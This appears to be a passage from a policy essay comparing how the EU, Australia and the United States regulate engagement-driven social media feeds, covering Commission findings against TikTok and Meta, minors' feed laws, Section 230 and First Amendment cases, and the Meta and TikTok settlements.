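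| Why existing safeguards fall short | People easily dismiss time reminders, and parental controls take time and skill | The same, and tips on a separate safety page do too little | Similar videos still appear too often, and viewing time outweighs "not interested" |
| Suggested changes | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time, improve controls, test regularly |

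The European Commission cites the same kinds of evidence in the first two cases, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026): the companies' risk reports, internal data and answers to questions, a review of research, and interviews with experts, some of them in behavioural addiction. Its claim that a constant supply of new posts puts the brain into "autopilot mode" is hard to assess, because the Commission doesn't name the studies behind it in the announcements. The points about night-time use and dismissed reminders are more specific, and the companies have the data to confirm or refute them. But night-time use is a measure of behaviour, so even if the figures are correct, the Commission still has to connect them to harm.

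The November finding concerns what people see rather than how long they stay. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* adds that, in the Commission's view, this could worsen existing eating disorders, and that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's stated wish to see less of something.

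TikTok told Gizmodo that the February finding was a "categorically false and entirely meritless" description of its platform, and promised to challenge it by every available means. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that in November TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users direct control over what they see. These replies don't settle the question of the weights, but TikTok's internal data could. Meta began its own defence phase in July. None of the three findings appears to have become a final decision by the end of November 2026.

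Following the suggestion to stop using viewing time would set one weight in the ranking formula to zero. For example, suppose a user has pressed "not interested" on several weight-loss videos but tends to watch them when they appear. A hypothetical formula gives each video one point for each second the user will probably watch, minus a penalty multiplied by the chance that the user will press "not interested".

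| Video | Expected seconds | Chance of "not interested" | Score, penalty 20 | Score, penalty 100 | Score, penalty 20, no viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 30 | 0.20 | 26.0 | 10.0 | −4.0 |
| Cooking | 20 | 0.02 | 19.6 | 18.0 | −0.4 |

The weight-loss video ranks first under the original formula. Increasing the penalty or removing viewing time puts the cooking video first. A regulator could check the removal more easily, because nobody can dispute whether a weight of zero is low enough. But many people never press a button, and without viewing time the feed would have very little information about them. Someone who likes sad videos would also still get more of them.

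### A duty without a measure or a threshold

An engineer can't make a feed "less engagement-oriented" without knowing which measure should change and by how much, and the Act specifies neither. The company therefore chooses both in its own risk assessment, and the Commission has to argue afterwards that the company chose badly.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows how this works in TikTok's 2025 report. TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly viewing videos that break no rules can harm well-being. Its main safeguard is software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok doesn't specify in the report how much repetition the software allows, writing only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, but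 these ratings cover a whole category of risks, including dangerous challenges and extended use.

TikTok justifies the lower rating partly by citing the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this is the wrong evidence, because the software deals with videos that TikTok allows. The number of removals doesn't show whether a teenager is still getting a fifth sad video in an hour. TikTok also reports how many people use its time-management tools, but not whether the tools help them.

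The missing number matters a great deal because a company could describe very different limits as safeguards against repetition. On a large Chinese short-video platform, a typical user receives about 400 videos a day. If TikTok never showed two sad videos in a row, it could still show such a user 200 of them. A limit of one in five would allow 80, and one in twenty would allow 20.

Engineers can enforce a limit on sad videos once somebody has set it and defined what counts as sad. A video about recovering from an eating disorder may help one viewer and upset another. Psychologists would have to study how much exposure does harm, and to whom.

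Even a good study would not settle whether a feed's consequences are "serious" under the Act, because that is a legal and political question. Suppose a study found that a feed lowers users' well-being by 0.04 standard deviations on average, which is too little for most people to notice. If well-being follows a bell curve and everyone's fell by the same amount, the share of users with poor mental health would rise from, say, 5% to about 5.4%. On a platform with 45 million users, that is about 190,000 more people.

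The Commission could answer part of this question in advance by requiring platforms to report how many minors see more than a set number of such videos a day, and to survey a holdout group whose feeds strictly limit those videos. Companies would then know what evidence to provide, and auditors could check it.

### Should the law prescribe the design?

Dittmer, who draws on Amnesty International's research, wants the EU to go further and set binding design standards. She thinks the Act is slow because regulators have to wait for a platform's own reports and then prove that those reports fall short, without having set clear standards first. She wants companies to prove with specific evidence that their products are safe. She also wants feeds to follow people's expressed preferences by default, and infinite scrolling and autoplay to end.

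Amnesty found that TikTok could take a child's account from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. The research doesn't show how many teenagers have this experience, but the speed at which the feed can narrow is a good reason to act before a long investigation ends.

Opponents can point out that the Act requires companies to manage risks but leaves the choice of measures largely to them. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and suggests that strategic and symbolic purposes explain the finding better. A court might rule that the Commission can reject an ineffective safeguard but can't require a particular replacement, though new legislation would remove that difficulty.

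It would not supply the missing evidence, though. Experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram can't isolate the effect of infinite scroll or autoplay. A platform required to remove infinite scroll might replace it with a large "more" button that has nearly the same effect. Well-meant rules can also backfire, as bedtime reminders did in China, and a statute is much harder to reverse than an eight-day campaign.

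Dittmer's demand for specific evidence is therefore more convincing than her list of features. A law could specify what a company must measure and what result it must reach, and let the company decide how. Lawmakers may reasonably ban a feature for children on weaker evidence, because children are less able to protect themselves and lose little if the ban proves unnecessary.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

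The Commission has proposed two further laws that contain some of these standards. It published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices and cover every business that sells to consumers, online or offline.

The DSA bans platforms from manipulating users through interface design, but it exempts practices covered by consumer and data protection law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new proposal would close this gap with a similar ban for all traders. The proposal would also let the Commission add to a blacklist of deceptive designs without passing a new law, and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements across much of the EU.

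Consumer law protects "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal changes the definition to include continuing to use a service. A design that manipulates people into continuing to scroll could then be unfair even if they never spend money.

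For adults, the main proposal on addictive features is a right to switch them off. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament consider this too weak. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, objects that a switch hidden in the settings leaves all the responsibility with users, while the app is built to undermine their choice. Her group wants non-personalised recommendations by default, and addictive features only for people who explicitly agree to them. The Parliament and the member states have yet to take a position. If they pass the law, businesses will have 12 months to comply after it enters into force.

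The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would be stricter. The act would generally bar children under 15 from having their own accounts on social networks with risky functions, according to the National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* (2026). Parents could open limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, who could use them for up to an hour a day. According to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*, platforms could not give users under 18 infinite scroll without stopping points, send them notifications during sleeping hours, or use profiling to build feeds that draw them into harmful content. Minors could also adjust and reset their recommendations.

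The DSA already addresses some of this. Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that Article 28 requires "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for minors, and that the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on it in July 2025. The guidelines describe optional measures for platforms, such as adapting their recommender systems. The KIDS Act would make many of these measures mandatory.

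The KIDS Act, which is only a proposal, would also shift the burden of proof, as Dittmer wants. A very large platform would have to submit a plan showing that its service was safe by design, and an independent auditor would assess the plan. The Commission would not have to prove harm first, but the auditor would still need to know how much exposure to sad videos is safe.

### Australia's right to opt out

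Australia has moved faster. The government released a draft of its Digital Duty of Care Bill on 8 September 2026 and introduced the bill in October. Parliament passed it on 25 November. The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech* reports that the law takes effect in 12 months, so Australians do not yet have the right it creates.

Australia's "My Feed, My Way" scheme will require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. In *My Feed, My Way* (2026), the Prime Minister of Australia explains that users can opt in to personalised recommendations or opt out, in which case they can have a feed of posts from accounts they follow. While the bill was before Parliament, the government also insisted that this feed must work as well as the personalised one and that the choice must persist after a user leaves the app,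 according to *Australia proposes switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations on social media*, a UA.News summary of a BBC report. Without these conditions, a platform could comply and still steer users back to the personalised feed.

The rest of the law resembles the DSA. Goel (2026) reports in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* that platforms must submit a risk assessment at least once a year and notify the regulator before making significant changes that could create new risks, including through addictive features. Users can sue a platform for breaching its duty. Fines can reach 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater.

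Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the law 36 to 23. The conservative opposition called the law an attack on free speech, and DIGI, an industry group, called it vague and rushed. DIGI also objected to letting the regulator use fake accounts and see information about how people use online services. The government had already responded to the concern about speech by dropping a clause that would have let ministers define harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says it won't let big tech have 'unfettered' access to kids*. The free speech objection applies least to the opt-out, because it lets users change their own feeds without removing anyone's posts.

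### How much an opt-out can achieve

An opt-out helps only the people who use it. Most of the experts described in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) would have preferred an unpersonalised feed by default. They have good reason, because few people change a default. But Australia's notification shows everyone the choice, so more people will probably opt out than if it were an ordinary setting.

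Estimates of how many people would switch off personalised recommendations vary widely. In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, one in five said they would, according to The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds*. In a poll mentioned by UA.News, almost half of Australians were willing to do so, while about two-thirds of Generation Z would keep the algorithm. In 2023, 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X were already using the chronological feed, which is closer to the lower figure.

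People who do switch can expect mixed results. In the experiments on chronological feeds, Facebook users saw less uncivil language but more untrustworthy content, and X users' political views did not detectably change. There is little evidence that switching makes people happier. Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, warns that people may see fewer posts from friends without an algorithm. Instagram has an interest in this argument, but it is plausible for anyone who follows a few accounts that post very often.

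Some of these drawbacks are avoidable, because a feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. A platform has to drop its predictions about the individual user, but it can keep the rest of the ranking formula:

S(i) = Σ wₐ · P(a | i) + Σ vₖ · Qₖ(i)

Here P(a | i) is the share of all users who take action a when they see post i, so a post gets the same score for everyone. The first sum favours popular posts, which could mean those that provoke the most replies. The quality signals in the second sum could still push down clickbait and false news. A European platform could offer this as its feed "not based on profiling", and an Australian one could use the second sum to order posts from followed accounts. This kind of feed might avoid the increase in untrustworthy content.

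The main reason for an opt-out is therefore that it gives users control, which is a value in its own right. Australia could test whether it also improves well-being. Platforms could send the notification to a random half of their users a few months before the rest, and researchers could survey both halves. If 20% of people opted out and their well-being rose by 0.05 standard deviations, the average difference between the halves would be only 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting it would take answers from about 157,000 people in each half, or about 56,000 if they had also answered the same questions beforehand and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.8. Only the platforms could reach so many people, so the regulator would have to make the survey a condition of the rollout.

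## Working within United States law on speech, liability and children

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Digital Services Act. American law on feeds comes mainly from state legislatures and lawsuits, and two doctrines limit both.

The First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech. It doesn't bind private companies, so a user whose post Facebook removes has no First Amendment claim against Facebook. Facebook, however, can invoke the amendment against a state. The amendment also protects choosing which of other people's words to publish. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. The government has to justify restricting any activity that judges find expressive.

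Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The victim of a libellous post can sue its author but not the platform. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that never looked at its users' posts would have been safer. Section 230 removed this penalty for moderating. It doesn't cover a company's own statements, and judges now disagree about whether a recommendation counts as one.

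### The question Moody v. NetChoice left open

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Five of the nine justices also said that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices, as an editor does, when they remove, label or demote posts under their own standards. These justices said a state can't override those choices to get a mix of opinions it prefers. Three other justices called this discussion non-binding.

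The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a platform expresses anything when its software shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

Most ranking formulas combine the company's own standards, such as a toxicity score applied to every reader, with predictions based on the user's past behaviour, such as the likelihood of a click. Two states have restricted feeds that use personal data in this way, but only for minors.

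### California's and New York's laws on minors' feeds

In 2024, California passed SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, and New York passed the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act. New York's attorney general released the final rules for the SAFE for Kids Act in July 2026. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes California's terms, and *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes New York's.

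| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted feed | Selects or orders users' posts "in whole or in part" by information about the user or device | Much the same, including information about the user's past interactions |
| Services covered | Those where such feeds are a significant part of the service | Those where users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds, with exemptions for most small platforms |
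| Rule for under-18s | No such feed without a parent's consent | The same, and no notifications about such feeds from midnight to 6 a.m. without a parent's consent |
| Parental controls | Time limit on such feeds, one hour a day by default, and a switch to a non-personalised feed | Parents can withdraw consent at any time |
| Key date | Age checks from 1 January 2027 | In force from 25 January 2027 |

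The first stage of California's restrictions on social media feeds covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors. MediaPost's *Tech Group Presses To Block Calif. Restrictions On Social Media Feeds* explains that from 2027 a platform will need a parent's consent for everyone it has not reasonably determined to be an adult. According to Mondaq's *New York Becomes First State To Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), New York can seek up to $5,000 per violation, and platforms there can't deny minors access because the minors or their parents refuse consent.

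Both definitions depend on whether the software uses personal data, not on what it predicts. A feed that uses a 15-year-old's history to predict which posts she will find worth her time is as restricted as one that predicts which she will click. Adding a quality signal to a personalised formula doesn't exempt it, because the definitions cover feeds based even "in part" on personal data. A feed ordered only by quality signals that are the same for everyone would be allowed. It is unclear whether California would allow value sliders like those Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested. Its law exempts express requests for particular media or creators, and setting a slider marked "caring" doesn't specify either.

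New York's stated reason for the law is health. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James and Governor Hochul Release Final SAFE for Kids Act* links personalised feeds to depression, anxiety, and eating and sleep disorders. But most of the research concerns time on social media as a whole, so the law uses personalisation as a proxy for harm, and nobody knows how accurate that proxy is.

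NetChoice sued on 23 November 2026 to block the New York rules. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026), a report by the news site FingerLakes1.com, the group argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and making adults give up privacy to keep a personalised feed. The rules require companies to offer at least one way to prove age without a government ID and limit what they may do with the information. These provisions reduce the burden on adults, but they still have to prove their age.

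### A California court answers the open question

NetChoice had already challenged SB 976. In December 2024, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law's feed provisions, though he blocked its limits on notifications at certain hours and a duty to disclose information. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit decided in 2025 that whether a feed expresses a platform's own message or only reflects users' preferences depends on the design of its algorithm. NetChoice therefore couldn't make the speech argument on its members' behalf, and Meta, TikTok and Google brought their own cases.

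Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its feeds are expressive compilations. TikTok said its message was that the videos fit its values and that the viewer will probably find them informative or entertaining. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and a group of scholars argued that profiling people's behaviour is not expression, because the software evaluates users, not messages.

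On 5 August 2026, Davila sided with California. He reasoned that each company was telling its users "we think you will find ____ interesting" and letting the software fill in the blank. When TikTok shows someone cat videos, nobody at the company has decided that cats are good, whereas people at a company that bans hate speech have made a moral judgement. Davila also thought the two processes were separable, since the platforms first apply their rules to the pool of posts and then personalise what remains. SB 976 does not regulate the first step.

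The companies replied that people choose what the software maximises. Davila didn't accept that setting engagement as a goal is expressive in itself. That position is compatible with the view that every weight is a choice of values, because a choice can involve values without communicating anything, as when a baker cuts the salt in a loaf for the customers' health.

The two steps are harder to separate in value-based ranking. Suppose a platform lowers a post's rank if it predicts an angry reaction. The prediction comes from the user's data, but the negative weight is the company's judgement about anger, and the score combines both. The ruling is also preliminary. Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and no higher court has yet ruled on whether a feed like theirs is speech.

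### Anderson v. TikTok

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" feed recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. She died after attempting it, and her mother sued. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but in August 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, revived much of it.

Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for information that others provide. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court had described a feed compiled according to a platform's own judgement as the platform's expression, but it had not decided whether this was true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The judges thought TikTok's feed was not of that kind, because its algorithm also used a viewer's age and other data. They concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and that Section 230 did not apply. They suggested that the answer might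 differ if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

Other appeals courts have reached the opposite conclusion. The Second and Ninth Circuits in 2019, and the Fourth Circuit in 2025, treated recommending posts as part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but did not.

A good argument against *Anderson* is that a newspaper is liable for a libellous letter because printing it was the newspaper's own act, and Congress removed exactly that kind of liability for online services. The ruling could also bring back the Prodigy problem, in which a company that exercises judgement takes on more risk than one that doesn't. The ruling's defenders can answer that Congress in 1996 was thinking of message boards, not software that picks a video for a particular child. They can add that companies shouldn't be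 able to call a feed their own speech when a state regulates it and then call it other people's speech when a parent sues. TikTok has come close to doing this, defending its feed in California as a message about its values and relying on Section 230 in Alabama.

### What a designer gains and risks

If *Moody* and *Anderson* are both right, a company that ranks by stated editorial values has a stronger defence against regulation but a weaker one against lawsuits. Some parts of this argument are better supported than others.

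| Part of the feed | Does the First Amendment protect it? | Does Section 230 block a lawsuit over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or demoting posts under written standards | Yes, according to the *Moody* majority | Generally yes |
| Recommending posts by predicted engagement | Open in the Supreme Court; probably not, according to Davila | Yes in the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits; open in the Third if the feed follows only the user's behaviour |
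| Recommending posts by stated values, such as informativeness | *Moody* suggests yes, but no court named here has ruled on such a feed | *Anderson* suggests no; the other three circuits' reasoning suggests yes |

Suppose a platform gives extra weight to videos its software scores as informative, and a confident but dangerous video about fasting scores highly. A teenager follows the advice and becomes ill. In Philadelphia, her lawyer could argue that the company had vouched for the video. A rival platform that showed her the same video because she had watched others like it did less to protect her, but it may have the better defence because it could say that its feed only responded to her behaviour.

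This gives companies a real but limited reason not to rank by values. A company that loses the protection of Section 230 mostly loses the ability to end a case early, before it has to hand over documents. It can still win, because the claimant has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. The First Amendment may also be a defence. In 2025, a divided New York appeals court dismissed lawsuits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, reasoning that Section 230 covered the platforms' recommendations and that the First Amendment would protect the recommendations if they were the platforms' own speech.

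Ranking purely by engagement wouldn't reduce a platform's legal risk much, because a large platform still has to moderate and the feed in *Anderson* was mostly personalised. A company that wants to rank by values would do better to write down its standards, apply them to all users alike, and record how much of each score came from the standards and how much from the user's history. These records would be its best evidence that the feed is expressive. It should also check the posts it promotes more carefully than those it merely allows, because under *Anderson* it may be liable for the posts it promotes.

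### The Los Angeles trial

Most claimants have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over the apps' design rather than the posts on them. The line between the two is hard to draw. In 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a large group of these cases, assessed the features one by one. She let claims about poor age checks and parental controls go ahead but held that Section 230 blocked claims about endless feeds and the lack of default time limits.

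The first case to reach a jury was in a California state court. The claimant, known as K.G.M., sued Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok, saying she had become addicted to social media in elementary school. Her lawyers claimed that the companies had built and refined their apps to keep children on them, despite knowing of dangers such as bullying and the promotion of self-harm, according to Sharp's *Is social media harmful for kids?*, a *Los Angeles Times* report from the start of the trial. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. In March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

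The psychological evidence in such a case has to show that an app harmed a particular person, which population studies can't do. Sharp calls the research on addiction disputed but growing, and cites a Pew survey in which one in five teenagers said social media had hurt their mental health, but neither shows what happened to K.G.M. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 heavy users become depressed, compared with 50 of every 1,000 otherwise identical light users (the figures are invented). Heavy use then accounts for 10 of the 60 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular one is only one in six. Lawyers therefore need evidence about the person, such as when her symptoms began and what else was happening in her life. A California jury has to find only that the app was a substantial factor, not that it was the sole cause.

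The verdict is therefore poor evidence about the average teenager, and a small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to some people. The verdict also doesn't separate the role of ranking from that of autoplay, notifications and the apps' other features.

*Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that all four companies facing a second Los Angeles trial settled, with Snap the last to do so, shortly before opening statements. The two teenage claimants blamed features including autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits, and one also said the apps had caused disordered eating. A trial might have added to the record, but the settlement terms are confidential, so other designers can learn nothing from them.

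### The Meta and TikTok settlements

The states' cases have changed the products more. In 2023, a group of states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by minors, illegally collecting data on children under 13, and misleading the public about safety. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the same day.

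TikTok settled with Alabama a month later, days before a trial. Alabama had claimed that the app's algorithm pushed young users towards increasingly intense videos about violence and self-harm, and that emergency visits for self-harm had soared as a result, according to Khaleej Times' *TikTok faces stricter age checks, new usage limits under Alabama settlement* (2026). Because of the settlement, no court tested this claim.

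The terms below come mainly from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and, for TikTok, from Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits for teens* (2026), which reproduces Alabama's list.

| For users under 18 | Meta | TikTok in Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours by default; one hour if rivals accept similar terms | Two hours |
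| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. by default; 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if rivals accept similar terms | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Interruptions | "Productive pause" prompts | Pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes |
| Feed | Option of a non-personalised feed | Non-personalised feed, which Alabama's list calls a default |
| Payment | $12 billion, and about $5 billion more if rivals accept similar terms | At least $100 million, and up to $300 million if 40 other attorneys general settle |

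Meta's settlement terms limit how long a teenager can use the feed but leave the ranking formula largely unchanged. A teenager who keeps the personalised version can still get posts ranked by predicted engagement for two hours a day. Infinite scroll also remains, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Parents can require the non-personalised feed and turn autoplay off, according to EPIC, but otherwise teenagers have to make the switch themselves, and few people change a default.

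An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the company doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, researchers may never see the best evidence on whether time limits help teenagers.

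The strangest part is that the company pays states more if they also bind its competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for this arrangement. One argument for binding every platform at once is that people who left Instagram before the 2020 election spent the time they saved on other apps. But the company also has a commercial motive for wanting its competitors bound.

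Keller's larger objection is that the settlements let states obtain by private agreement, without public oversight, what the First Amendment would stop them from requiring by law. For example, Davila blocked California's limits on notifications at certain hours, but Meta has now agreed to silence notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. by default. A company may give up its own rights in a settlement, but teenagers also have a right to receive information, and they were not consulted.

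The states' other main claim, deception, concerns what a company says about its product, so it depends much less on whether ranking is speech. The settlement bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. A company that advertised a new ranking as good for well-being after its own holdout test had shown no effect would risk a deception lawsuit.

### Suing after harm or setting rules first

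Liability makes a company pay for harm but lets it decide how to prevent that harm. This suits feeds because the company knows far more about its ranking than any legislature does. The sums can be large enough to matter. Sharp counted at least 2,500 pending cases at the start of the Los Angeles trial, and a $6 million award in each would total $15 billion. Lawsuits also reveal internal research, as one did with Meta's Project Mercury.

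That last advantage has a drawback: the threat of lawsuits can discourage the research that value-based ranking depends on, because a company that never studies whether its feed harms people has no damaging study to hand over. Lawsuits also come late, and they work best for severe injuries to identifiable people. Nobody will sue over a loss of 0.04 standard deviations in well-being, even if millions of people share it. And a jury that finds a company negligent doesn't say which design would have been acceptable, so a cautious company might remove videos about recovering from an eating disorder along with the harmful ones.

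When rules are set in advance, companies know what to do before anyone gets hurt, and their competitors are bound by the same rules. The weakness of this approach is that lawmakers have to choose the design. New York and California chose to restrict personalised feeds, including ones that might be good for teenagers. Parents may approve the old feed without much thought. Mondaq warns of a patchwork of state requirements, and each new law has to survive a First Amendment challenge that can take years.

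A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring large platforms to survey teenagers every year, with and without a personalised feed, and letting people sue a company that found harm and did nothing. Companies would then have to do the research even if they feared the results, but they could still choose their own remedy. A court might still block the law if it made companies publish the findings, since Davila also blocked SB 976's disclosure requirement.
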